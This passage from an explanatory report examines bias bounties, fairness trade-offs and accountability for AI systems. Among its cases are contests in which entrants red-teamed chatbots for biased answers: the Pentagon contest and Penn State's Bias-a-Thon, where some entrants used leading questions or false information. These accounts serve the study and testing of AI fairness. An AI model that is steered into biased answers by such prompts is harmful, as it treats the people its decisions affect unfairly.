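Twitter's prize fund came to less than $240 per entry, and about 25 entrants received nothing. Kayser-Bril points out in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that bounties for security bugs pay more. A company can lose customers and face legal penalties over a security hole, whereas the people harmed by a biased algorithm often aren't paying customers, and regulators seldom intervene. Kenway and colleagues add that Twitter gave no reward or recognition to the users who first exposed the cropping fault.

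Kayser-Bril also considered the cropping software relatively unimportant. Twitter did not give entrants access to the algorithms that chose which posts and advertisements people saw. This is a fair criticism of what the contest could achieve, but a company running its first bounty had good reason to start with software it had already studied and published.

The researcher Paola Lopez, whose article Kucenko and colleagues summarise, objected that entrants could submit pictures and see the scores and crops but not learn how the model produced them. In her view, Twitter gained a reputation for transparency and a lot of free research while giving away little power. Kucenko and colleagues still class the access as "open box" because entrants had the model and code. The winners used this access to demonstrate biases, but it would not have let anyone investigate Twitter's decision to use the software.

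Dennler and colleagues argue that bounties cannot be an effective form of auditing unless the affected communities own them, because a company that writes the rules can exclude the most awkward questions, such as whether the system should exist at all. Community ownership would reduce this conflict of interest, but the company would still control access to the system and any repairs, so a community group would also need some legal or commercial power over the company.

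### Replacing the judges with a calculation

Twitter's judges had to compare harms as different as stereotyping and lost income. The bounty in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) avoids such comparisons by paying for only one kind of unfairness, where a model makes more mistakes about a group than necessary.

An entrant submits two things: a rule that identifies the members of a group, and a model that makes better predictions for them. The organiser tests both on held-out data, meaning records that entrants have never seen. If the improvement is large enough, the updated system uses the new model for people in the group and the old one for everyone else. The entrant's reward can then depend on this quantity:

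*Fall in overall error = group's share of all people × fall in the group's error rate*

For example, if a group makes up 10% of people and its error rate falls from 30% to 18%, overall error falls by 1.2 percentage points (0.10 × 12). If the error rate for everyone else is 10%, the overall rate goes from 12% to 10.8%. Nobody outside the group is affected, because the old model still makes their predictions.

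Requiring a rule and a better model makes the bounty harder to enter, but each requirement prevents a problem. An entrant who submitted only a handful of bad results might have picked unlucky cases, but a rule has to work on the held-out records too. Some errors are unavoidable, such as those a face recognition system makes on blurry photos, so entrants have to prove that improvement is possible by submitting a better model.

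The main risk is that entrants learn the quirks of the held-out data by submitting thousands of variations and seeing which ones pass. Globus-Harris and colleagues limit this by telling entrants only whether the organiser has accepted an entry, and by capping the number of accepted entries. Their formula requires about 5.5 million held-out records to check 1,000 entries with a threshold of five percentage points and a 5% risk of failure. Checking 2,000 entries would take only about 7% more. These are worst-case figures, and an organiser might do well with far less data, but without the formal guarantee.

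### Protecting the groups that came first

Groups can overlap, so an improvement for one may undo an earlier improvement for another. In an invented example with 1,000 held-out records, the organiser has already accepted a better model for people over 50, and a new entrant submits one for people without a degree. A hundred people belong to both groups.

| | Errors among 200 people over 50 | Errors among 400 people without a degree |
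|---|---|---|
| Before the new entry | 30 (15%) | 100 (25%) |
| With the new model | 50 (25%) | 60 (15%) |
| After the repair | 30 (15%) | 40 (10%) |

The new model is much better for younger people without a degree but worse for older people without one. The organiser's software detects that errors among the over-50s have risen and adds a rule that sends everyone over 50 back to the earlier version. This repair benefits both the over-50s and people without a degree, because the earlier version was also better for people who belong to both groups. The software then checks all the accepted groups again, in case the repair has harmed one of them.

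The protection is approximate. A group's error rate can rise above its best earlier level by as much as the acceptance threshold divided by the group's share of the population. With a threshold of 0.5 percentage points, that is 5 points for a group that makes up 10% of the population, but 50 points for one that makes up 1%. So the guarantee gives a very small group almost no protection, although the actual increase may be much smaller.

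The same threshold limits how many entries the organiser can accept. If overall error starts at 12% and every accepted entry cuts it by at least 0.5 points, there can be at most 24 acceptances, including repairs, before no errors remain. The formal limit is about twice as high because tests on a sample can overstate an improvement. The organiser can also set a budget, since at $1,000 per point of real improvement it could never owe more than $12,000.

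But for a group that makes up 0.4% of people, even eliminating every error the model made about them could never meet a threshold of 0.5 points. The reward also depends on the group's size, as it did in Twitter's contest. A statistical reason for this is that a small group provides too few records for a reliable test. An organiser could partly solve the problem by collecting more records from small groups and testing those groups separately.

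### Two trials with students

In 2022, Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified bias bounty with 83 students in 36 teams at the University of Pennsylvania. Each team worked on its own copy of a model that made predictions from US census data, so they could not build on one another's improvements. Most of the successful teams combined automated searches with their own ideas about which groups to examine, and they did better than teams that relied on automation alone.

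One of the best teams made 15 accepted improvements and reduced its model's overall error from 27.96% to 16.68%. Nearly all of that reduction came from the first two, a new model for men and another for women. Together these covered everyone, so they amounted to replacing a weak starting model. The other 13 improvements lowered the overall error by only 0.3 percentage points, although some made a large difference to a small group. For people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business, for instance, the error rate fell from 22.6% to 14.5%.

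The last accepted group made up only 0.09% of people, and its error rate fell from 56% to 32%. Those percentages would fit a group of 25 people with errors falling from 14 to 8, a drop that could easily be luck. The trial also left out the protection against entrants learning the quirks of the held-out data.

*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial, in which 139 students spent about a month in 2023 improving one shared model of people's incomes. They worked in 45 teams and submitted 6,914 entries. One team generated 3,137 of these automatically, which created a long queue for everyone else. The organisers recommend a daily limit on entries.

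Only 11 teams had entries accepted into the shared model, for a total of 20 entries. Across the trial, excluding the team that flooded the queue, the organisers accepted 25.8% of entries whose groups people had chosen by hand and 13.6% of automated ones. This is some evidence that human knowledge helps, although the students chose their own methods and may have differed in skill. The final shared model's error was only about 0.01% lower than that of the best team's model.

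The acceptance threshold was difficult to set. When the organisers simulated the contest again, a higher threshold made the final model less accurate, and a lower one let in changes that worked better on the test data than on new data. Early entrants also had an advantage, because the easiest improvements earned the most points. One team made the first seven improvements. The organisers suggest raising the rewards as the contest goes on, which would be fairer to late entrants but could tempt people to hold back good entries.

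### When the data are wrong

The formal method can only correct mistakes that show up in the organiser's own data. The dataset from Barcelona's employment agency, for example, contained nobody aged 55 or over. That group's share of the held-out records would be zero, so no entry about it could pass. An entrant could collect new data about older candidates, but the organiser would have no independent records to check it against. Globus-Harris and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

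Missing information causes a similar difficulty. If the supermarket's records don't include experience gained abroad, the screener may judge immigrants badly, and no entrant can build a model that uses the missing facts. But if many skilled people try and fail to reduce a group's error rate, the bounty could at least draw attention to the gap, and the organiser should probably look for better data about that group.

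Wrong labels are worse, because the method can reward an entrant for reproducing them. Suppose a screener has to predict managers' ratings, and 40 of the 100 women in the held-out data did their jobs well, but prejudiced managers gave only 25 of them good ratings. A model that correctly recognised all 40 would be marked as making 15 mistakes, while one that recognised only the 25 would get a perfect score. The organiser would then accept the second model as an improvement and pay the entrant who submitted it.

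Even with accurate labels, an employer might not be able to use the result. The successful student team began with separate models for men and women, but US law forbids employers from adjusting the results of employment tests by sex or race. The method is also designed to make predictions as accurate as possible for each group, which may leave the groups with very different error or selection rates.

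Human judges can consider evidence that a calculation can't include. In a contest like Twitter's, someone could have submitted interviews with the 15 women whom the managers underrated and argued that the ratings themselves were the problem.

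## What have bias bounties found, and why are there so few?

Bias bounties are rare, and few of them have tested a system that an organisation actually uses. Kucenko and colleagues searched for programmes and found five, all run by American organisations:

| Organiser | Year | What entrants worked on | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Its own photo-cropping software | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit | 2022 | A new model for labelling faces | $16,000 |
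| US Defense Department | 2024 | An open-source chatbot, with invented military tasks | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform | From 2024 | Customers' language-model applications | Varies |
| Humane Intelligence | From 2024 | Mostly datasets and new models | About $10,000 per contest |

The public contests lasted between one week and two months. Together they offered $76,900 over four years, which is less than many technology companies pay one engineer for a year.

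The search ended in November 2024 and covered only pages in English. Humane Intelligence has organised more contests since then, but no other company seems to have opened its own tool to the public as Twitter did.

### The Pentagon's chatbot contest

The Defense Department's contest opened in late January 2024 and ran for about six weeks. Anyone in the United States could enter, and entrants didn't need to write code. They typed requests into a chat window connected to an open-source language model and looked for answers that favoured or discriminated against a protected group in a plausible military setting. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings went through to a final round, where the first prize was $9,000.

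The winner, a security specialist called Keith Hoodlet, described his results in securingdev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to treat senior officers as men. When he asked which companies' proposals should go forward, it regularly chose companies led by men with traditionally English names. It picked women for human resources and men for software development. For medical research it tended to select young men, even when his prompt told it to select a diverse group.

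Given the medical example, any employer that plans to fix a biased model by adding "be fair" to its instructions has good reason to test whether that works. One model's failure doesn't prove that such instructions never work.

Some of Hoodlet's evidence is weaker than it looks. In one test the model picked the same three people out of five, ten times in a row. He put the odds of that happening at random at less than 0.06%, though they would be far lower, about one in a billion. But the result only rules out random choice, since a model that always picked the first three names on a list would produce it too. Hoodlet writes that he later moved towards controlled tests, like the ones with paired CVs.

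Craig Martell, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the results of its new bias bounty "could powerfully impact future DOD AI policies and adoption" (Nextgov, *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*, 2024). It is hard to tell whether they did. The Pentagon had announced two bias bounties, but Kucenko and colleagues could find no information about the second.

It did commission a larger exercise from Humane Intelligence. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025), more than 200 participants, including military clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three language models on summarising patients' notes and giving medical advice. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases, some related to demographics. The department's announcement, reposted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced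 AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, mentions a financial bounty only for the earlier contest, so the larger exercise was probably ordinary red-teaming with volunteers.

The department planned to turn the medical findings into standard tests for future suppliers. But it didn't name the models or describe the biases, so any civilian hospital using one of the same models couldn't use the findings to help its patients.

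### Testing systems that people use

Bugcrowd, which helped run the Pentagon's contest, sells private bias bounties to companies and government agencies. Selected testers look for bias in a customer's language-model application, and Bugcrowd checks their reports and ranks them by severity. Testers are paid once the customer approves a finding, and more serious findings earn more.

This service can cover systems that affect real people, which most of the public contests did not. Its weakness is that the customer both approves the findings and would have to fix the faults. Bugcrowd's announcement reports no results, and customers have little reason to publish theirs.

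In Penn State's "Bias-a-Thon" contest, members of the public looked for prompts that made widely used chatbots give biased answers. Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* reports that 52 people submitted 75 prompts, tried on eight AI models. When the researchers repeated the prompts on several models, 53 prompts produced similar answers. The biases fell into eight categories, including age, disability, language and a preference for Western countries' history.

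The winning entry showed that the models consistently rated people with clear skin as more trustworthy than people with acne, and people with high cheekbones as more employable than people with low cheekbones. An auditor who compared only the groups named in discrimination law would probably have missed this bias based on looks.

The 53 prompts don't show how often ordinary users encounter bias, because entrants submitted the prompts that worked. Some entrants also used leading questions or gave the model false information. A recruiter who just pastes in a CV might get a fairer answer.

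### Contests to build something new

The other organisers mostly asked entrants to build a model or improve a dataset. This work can be useful, but it can't show whether a particular bank or employer is treating an applicant unfairly.

Bias Buccaneers, whose founders had organised Twitter's contest, gave entrants 15,000 computer-generated faces, only some of them labelled. Entrants built models to label each face by skin tone, perceived gender and age group. They scored points if their models were accurate, were similarly accurate across groups, and ran on efficient code. A company could use such a model to check whether its photo software works equally well for different people, but the contest didn't examine any company's software.

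*Algorithmic Bias Bounties*, the founders' account published by the OECD in January 2023, was optimistic. They had informal commitments for at least two more contests that year. But they were largely paying for the programme themselves, and wrote that a lasting one would need secure computing, sponsors and full-time staff. Kucenko and colleagues later found no published winners and no further contests, and the organisation's website was no longer working.

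Humane Intelligence has lasted longer, and its *Bias Bounty* page lists four sets of challenges in 2024 and 2025. The first used data from the public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON. Beginners looked for gaps in the data and wrote prompts to fill them, while advanced entrants built software to predict which prompts would make a model produce bad answers. Bias was one of three topics, alongside factual errors and misleading answers.

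Later challenges had less to do with unfair decisions about people. In one, entrants trained software to recognise disguised extremist images. Another, with the Indian Forest Service, was about choosing where to plant trees. The fourth set, in late 2025, was closer to everyday discrimination because it was about making video-calling platforms work better for neurodivergent people, such as those with autism. Zoom gave a small cash grant towards it, according to Zoom's *Humane Intelligence* page. The company deserves some credit for supporting a contest about products like its own, but letting outsiders test its software would be a much bigger commitment.

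In 2026 Humane Intelligence moved its bounties to Zindi, a data science platform with users in more than 185 countries. It hoped to cut costs by standardising the scoring, and to attract people without advanced degrees. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026), scheduled for 28 August to 31 October, offered $10,000 for measuring gaps in a free digital map of the United States. The organisers suspected that the communities most exposed to fire, heat and drought were also the worst mapped, which could delay ambulances and evacuations.

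Automatic scoring makes a contest like this cheap to run, but it changes what entrants are paid for. They ranked higher the closer they came to gap scores that the organisers had already calculated. Each entry also received a bias scorecard, which didn't affect the ranking. Only a separate $500 prize, a twentieth of the money, was reserved for telling the organisers something they didn't know, and it rewarded the most important pattern that the automatic scoring had missed.

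Money is still a problem. A foundation paid for the mapping contest, and Humane Intelligence is raising funds for its future bounties, according to its *Our History & Milestones* page.

### Why companies stay away

The research firm Forrester predicted that about half a dozen companies would launch bias bounties in 2022, according to Communications of the ACM. It expected most of them to be in financial services, because banks are heavily regulated and must avoid mistakes. None of the five programmes that Kucenko and colleagues found belonged to a bank.

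One obstacle is that organisers and entrants disagree about what counts as bias. The Pentagon's organisers started without an agreed way to classify or score findings. They rejected some of Hoodlet's reports because the model had hedged, for instance by calling women "likely" to be caretakers at home. Others passed the technical checks, but the client decided that the answers weren't biased and gave no reasons. The client's view may be defensible, since a cautious statement about averages can be accurate. But rejecting findings without explanation will annoy a company's best testers, while accepting every finding will mean paying for trivial complaints.

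Checking the reports also costs money. Hoodlet alone submitted 150. If the other 34 finalists had averaged 50 each, the organisers would have had 1,850 reports to check. At 20 minutes per report and $50 an hour, that would have taken about 617 hours and cost roughly $31,000, more than the contest's prize fund. Software can now repeat a prompt hundreds of times for very little money, which should reduce this cost, but somebody still has to decide whether the answer is unfair.

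Companies may also fear the consequences of running a bounty. Kucenko and colleagues summarise the AI commentator Lance Eliot's list of worries: a bounty could look like an admission of bias, attract bad headlines, or reveal that the company has to rebuild or withdraw a model. A confirmed finding, like a written assessment, could also help an applicant's lawyer.

Security bounties can embarrass companies just as much as bias bounties, but companies usually have more to lose from a security flaw than from bias. This is why Kayser-Bril looked to regulators to make bias bounties worthwhile.

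These explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from commentators and researchers rather than from companies that considered a bounty and rejected it. Forrester's reasoning about banks may have been backwards, because a heavily regulated company has the most to lose from written proof of discrimination. Companies can also hire outside testers privately, so the shortage of public bounties doesn't show that they never pay outsiders to look for bias.

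Making bounties more attractive to companies could make them worse for everyone else. A company could make entrants sign a confidentiality agreement to limit bad publicity, but this would stop them from warning the public. It could also limit entry to experienced testers to reduce the number of poor reports, but this would exclude many people who have experienced the bias. Most winners already have technical backgrounds, and David Barnard-Wills, a researcher quoted by Tech Monitor, warned that "the language of hacking" may put off the communities that suffer the discrimination.

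### Should the people affected run the bounty?

In their 2022 workshops, Dennler and colleagues asked nine small teams what queer people would want from a bias bounty.

Six of the nine teams raised concerns about the risks of taking part. Someone who reports a harm she experienced as a lesbian may reveal her sexuality to the company, or to her family if the report becomes public. Entrants may also have to read a lot of abuse. Teams suggested anonymous reports, content warnings and extra protection for young people.

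Workshop participants also raised concerns about what a bounty leaves out. Seven teams discussed software that puts people in categories that don't fit them, or that can't handle a change in someone's identity. A face-labelling contest like the Bias Buccaneers' could reward an entrant for guessing gender more accurately, but some participants would have asked why software should guess it. One team asked whether employers should use algorithms in hiring at all.

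Dennler and colleagues recommend community ownership, in which a community group would decide whether a bounty was appropriate, write the rules and judge the entries. Companies could contribute money and access to their systems but would not be in charge. One team wanted communities to be able to veto an AI system, and another suggested that local youth centres look after the data while technology companies provide only the tools.

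Community ownership would solve a problem, because the Pentagon's client and Bugcrowd's customers could reject findings they didn't like. But the workshop is limited evidence that queer people in general want it, because only two of the nine teams discussed who should own a bounty, and everyone there was attending a specialist conference on fairness in computing. People with less technical knowledge might prefer a simple complaints line that somebody answers.

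The practical objection to giving outsiders a veto is that few companies would agree to it. Kucenko and colleagues note that organisations may see even joint design as an extra burden, and that it may not be feasible yet. They suggest trying it in case studies first. Their survey, which Dennler co-wrote, found only one company willing to open its own tool, and that company had written the rules itself.

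A community group could test a product that anyone can use, such as a public chatbot, without the developer's agreement. It would need its own funding, and the developer could block its accounts. Dennler and colleagues suggest grants or mutual aid, in which people contribute work because it helps their own community. These could support a small project, but it would be unfair to expect people harmed by a system to keep testing it indefinitely without pay.

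### Protection for uninvited testers

Researchers who test a company's AI without an invitation risk a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies voluntarily promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow established rules for reporting faults, and not to suspend their accounts. The company would not be the only judge of what counts as good faith.

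Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a summary of the safe harbor proposal, reports that none of seven leading developers offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, another account of the proposal, explains that Meta and Anthropic promised to protect research on ordinary security problems, such as breaking into accounts, but not broader research into whether a model is trustworthy. OpenAI widened its protection after reading an early draft.

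Shayne Longpre and colleagues developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers, and disclosure programmes that cover more than security. They also wanted a way to send each report to every organisation it affects. This would be especially useful for bias, because many companies build products on the same language model. If the supermarket chain's model favours some names over others, other employers that rent the model probably have the same problem, and a bounty run by the chain wouldn't warn them.

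A reporting system costs less than a contest and can stay open all year. But if it pays nothing, it will depend on reports from academics, campaigners and people already angry about how an AI system treated them.

The bounty platform HackerOne now has a framework that offers some of this protection. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to relax some of their terms of service, and to support a researcher if someone else makes a claim over authorised work, according to HackerOne (2026). The US Justice Department promised in 2022 not to prosecute good-faith security research, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) quotes HackerOne's legal chief as saying this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

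HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide describes the framework as optional, whereas the platform's protection for security research is on by default for new programmes. Adopting the framework doesn't expand the set of systems that a company lets people test. It also covers only AI that the company owns or controls, so if the supermarket chain adopted it, the developer could still threaten legal action against a researcher who tested the screener.

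### What AI developers pay for

The large AI developers run their own bounties, but these mostly haven't covered bias. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of a model's answers. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for ways round its safeguards in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Under its AI bounty of October 2025, Google paid for security faults and told people to report offensive content through the product's feedback button.

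Google reasoned that its safety teams need to study such content over time and retrain the model, and that rewarding a single report does little to help. This is a fair point about one offensive answer, but it is less convincing for a careful test of 400 pairs of CVs, which takes days of work and gives the company much more information than a click on a feedback button.

OpenAI also pays a network of outsiders to red-team its models. According to CyberScoop, the company chooses the members and decides what work to commission from them, and some may work only five to ten hours a year. The network may well include experts on discrimination, but OpenAI might not ask them to look for it.

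### What naming companies achieved

The best evidence that outsiders can get bias fixed comes from an audit no company requested. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ guessed people's gender from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each company's software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results to the companies before publishing them and naming the companies.

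In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the companies' updated software. They also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, retest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
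| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit improved a great deal and did better than the two it hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos. Those two could have read the audit and checked their own products, but they still made about as many mistakes as the named companies had made before the publicity. This suggests that companies respond mainly to criticism of themselves.

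The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon or Kairos, which may also have been improving. The named companies may already have been working on updates, and they knew what kind of test to expect. Some of their improvement might not carry over to blurry photographs or to people who don't look like members of parliament. Even so, such large, quick gains are stronger evidence of change than any bias bounty has produced.

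Some people objected to any software that guesses gender from a face, however accurate, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender-guessing feature.

The researchers could do all this because the companies sold access to their software. People rejected by the supermarket's screener can't buy access to it. A researcher could send the chain hundreds of invented applications, but she might break the website's terms, waste recruiters' time, and see only who got an interview. New York's law solves the access problem by making employers open their hiring tools to an auditor, but the employer chooses the auditor.

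## Who decides when fairness goals conflict, and who answers for the decision?

Nobody had a reason to object when Microsoft cut its error rate for darker-skinned women. Many findings are harder to act on, because making a system fairer by one measure makes it less fair by another. More testing can't settle which measure should take priority. Someone has to choose, and the people disadvantaged by that choice will want to know who made it.

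### Equal reliability, unequal errors

Suppose a court uses a tool that flags defendants it predicts are likely to be arrested again, and judges may keep flagged people in jail before trial. Here are invented results for 100 defendants from each of two groups. The court released all of them while testing the tool, so it knows who was arrested again.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
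| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged by the tool | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged but not arrested again | 20 | 8 |

The tool looks even-handed to a judge because, in each group, it catches 60% of the people who are arrested again, and 60% of the people it flags are arrested again. It looks less even-handed to defendants who would not be arrested again, because it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 such people in Group A and 8 of the 80 in Group B. The false positive rates are therefore 40% and 10%.

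The gap follows from the base rates, which are 50% and 20%. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician then at Carnegie Mellon University, showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Take a group of N people with base rate p. If the tool catches a share T of the pN people who have the trait, it makes TpN correct flags. If a share R of all its flags are right, then each correct flag comes with (1 − R)/R wrong ones, which makes TpN(1 − R)/R wrong flags in total. All of these fall on the (1 − p)N people without the trait. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of those people gives:

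*False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − R)/R × T*

With T and R both at 60%, the last two factors multiply to 0.4 in both groups. The first factor is 1 for Group A (0.5/0.5) and 0.25 for Group B (0.2/0.8). If the tool is equally reliable and catches the same share of cases in both groups, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no wrong flags.

The court could equalise the false positive rates by lowering Group A's to 10%. To keep 60% of its flags right, the tool would then have to catch only 15% of Group A's cases instead of 60%. Or the court could raise Group B's rate to 40%. The tool would then wrongly flag 32 people in Group B to catch the same 12, and only 27% of its flags in that group would be right.

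In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for tools that give scores. The supermarket's hiring screener has the same problem in reverse. It makes mistakes equally often in both groups, but 80% of the people it selects from Group A are suitable, compared with 57% of those it selects from Group B.

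The researchers were responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool that courts used in Broward County, Florida. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own figures largely supported this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with higher-risk ratings did have a new arrest. Both sides' calculations were correct, and the groups' overall rates of new arrest differed, at about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

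### Ways to ease the conflict

Nobody disputes the algebra, but there are good reasons to think that it forces fewer painful choices than it first appears to.

The base rates may be wrong. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so part of the difference between 50% and 20% could come from policing. Suppose 15 of the 50 new arrests in Group A were for minor offences that police ignore in Group B's neighbourhoods. Excluding those arrests to make the counts comparable lowers Group A's base rate to 35%. A tool that predicted only the remaining offences, with T and R still at 60%, would have false positive rates of about 22% for Group A and 10% for Group B. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 12. To make this correction, the court would need evidence about policing that it may not have.

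A better model also helps. If T and R both rose to 90%, the false positive rates would be 10% and 2.5%. Group A's rate would still be four times Group B's, but the tool would wrongly flag 7 people instead of 28. Improving the model is more promising for tasks like reading number plates than for predicting what people will do over the next two years, which COMPAS got right about two-thirds of the time.

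The court could also change what happens to the people it flags. Some defendants miss a hearing because they forget the date. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah reported in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020) that clearer forms and text-message reminders cut missed court dates in New York City by 13% to 21%. An extra text message does almost no harm to a wrongly flagged defendant, so unequal false positive rates would hardly matter. But the fairness goals still conflict when the court is worried about violent crime, because a text message can't replace detention.

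The remaining choice, about which mistakes matter more, is political. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) estimated from the Broward County data that equalising false positive rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by about 7%, compared with detaining the riskiest people. The statisticians who produce such an estimate have no special authority to decide whether a county should accept the extra crime to spare more innocent Black defendants from jail.

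Dropping the tool would not avoid the choice between fairness goals, because the same algebra applies to a judge who decides by instinct, though the judge's error rates are harder to see. In hiring, US regulators made part of that choice for employers by adopting the four-fifths rule, which puts selection rates first. Courts, banks and benefits offices often have no such rule. Amsterdam, for example, had to choose a measure for its own welfare fraud model.

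### Who signs, and what they have to write down

The person who makes this choice is sometimes a named official and sometimes nobody in particular.

| Who decides | What they must record | Who can question them |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: the department, with a named senior official | The full questionnaire, which the department publishes | The Treasury Board's staff; the public |
| EU: the deployer, as an organisation | The six descriptions that Article 27 requires | The national regulator |
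| US: an agency's chief AI officer, when granting a waiver | A written justification; a public summary | The White House budget office |
| A company's release committee | Whatever company policy requires | The company's executives |

In Canada, a department must name the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme and describe who is accountable for the system, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The Secretariat oversees compliance and can ask for documents that support the department's answers. Journalists and members of parliament can then question a named official. But the official may know little about the system, particularly if the department bought it. The Secretariat tells departments to ask their lawyers whether trade secrets will limit their testing of such a system, and it would be unfair to blame an official for faults that a contract prevented her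 from finding.

Article 27 puts the duty on the deployer and doesn't require a named individual to accept the risk. If a hospital's screener rejects too many women, the regulator can question the hospital, but the hospital may struggle to identify who decided the risk was acceptable.

The American waiver is the most explicit of these powers. Memorandum M-25-21 lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard, such as testing, only after determining in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical work. The agency reports the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget. Obstruction of critical work is a broad ground, and the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, but the waiver does require a written reason, which most companies don't.

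A company's committee can be stricter than any of these. Google's reviewers turned down the lending project in 2020, though no law required them to. But they answered to Google's management, and the public learned of the decision only because Reuters reported it a year later. If the committee had approved the project, outsiders would have had even less to examine.

None of these rules requires whoever decides to record which fairness measure they chose and what they gave up by choosing it. Canada comes closest, because its questionnaire covers how the system performs for clients with different identities, but in its guide the Secretariat doesn't ask departments to justify their measure of performance. The Dutch IAMA does require a team to choose and defend a measure of quality.

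The record could be short. The court in the example might write that it chose equal reliability, that it expects to wrongly flag 20 people in Group A and 8 in Group B, and that equal false positive rates of 10% would have meant catching about 8 people in Group A instead of 30. It would also state where the base rates came from and who approved the choice. This would be far more useful to a defendant's lawyer than a statement that the court had tested the tool for bias.

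### Who gets to define the harm

A person who signs off on a decision is accountable for it only if someone else can challenge it. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By that definition, the company committee in the table is accountable to its own executives but not to the people the system affects.

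Metcalf, Moss and colleagues build on this in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They argue that people construct an "impact" when they decide what to measure and who may judge the result, rather than finding it ready-made. An assessor who makes those decisions alone sets the standard for judging her own organisation, which can then score well while the harm continues. Metcalf and colleagues want the affected people to help decide what counts as an impact.

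The Canadian visa system is a good example of this, because applicants complained about waiting and officials gave it little weight. If assessors don't list waiting as an impact, they won't measure it.

But having an outsider define the impact doesn't guarantee a better definition. New York City defined it for employers, and its median-based measure can hide a large gap among the applicants whom recruiters consider. Insiders also know things that outsiders would struggle to discover. Employees of the audio-streaming company spotted that its software ignored musicians with too few tracks. A panel of musicians might have suspected this but could hardly have traced it to a particular rule.

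Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, starts from this dependence on insiders in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Developers alone hold much of the information an assessment needs, so any legal duty to assess leaves them room to interpret it. Selbst expects companies to use that room to avoid liability and protect profits, and they may end up completing the paperwork without thinking about harm.

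He still supports assessments because they have two purposes. The first is to make companies consider harm early, which he thinks will be difficult in the short term. The second is to produce documents for regulators to learn from, which can succeed even if companies comply imperfectly. He also suggests fitting the requirement to records engineers already keep, so that they don't see it as paperwork imposed from outside.

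Sonia Katyal puts more faith in companies. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article written around 2019, she argues that it is a mistake to look only to the state, because legislators had been reluctant to act and the companies that design AI know far more about it than the public does. She proposes codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection matters most to her case, because a company's expertise is less likely to serve only the company if employees can safely reveal what it has hidden.

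Katyal wrote before most assessment laws existed, so her description of idle legislators is out of date, but her point about expertise still holds, and Selbst accepts much of it. They differ mainly in how much they expect a company's interests to distort the result. What happened to Twitter's ethics team supports Selbst here, since its expertise lasted only as long as the owner was willing to pay for it. A sensible arrangement would have insiders explain what a system does, affected people help decide which effects count, and someone with public authority choose between fairness measures when they conflict. For private employers, a court usually makes that choice, and only after the harm has occurred.

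### How Colorado divides the blame

When a developer and a deployer both contribute to a harm, each can blame the other. The supermarket chain can say it didn't build the screener, and the developer can say it didn't reject anyone. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

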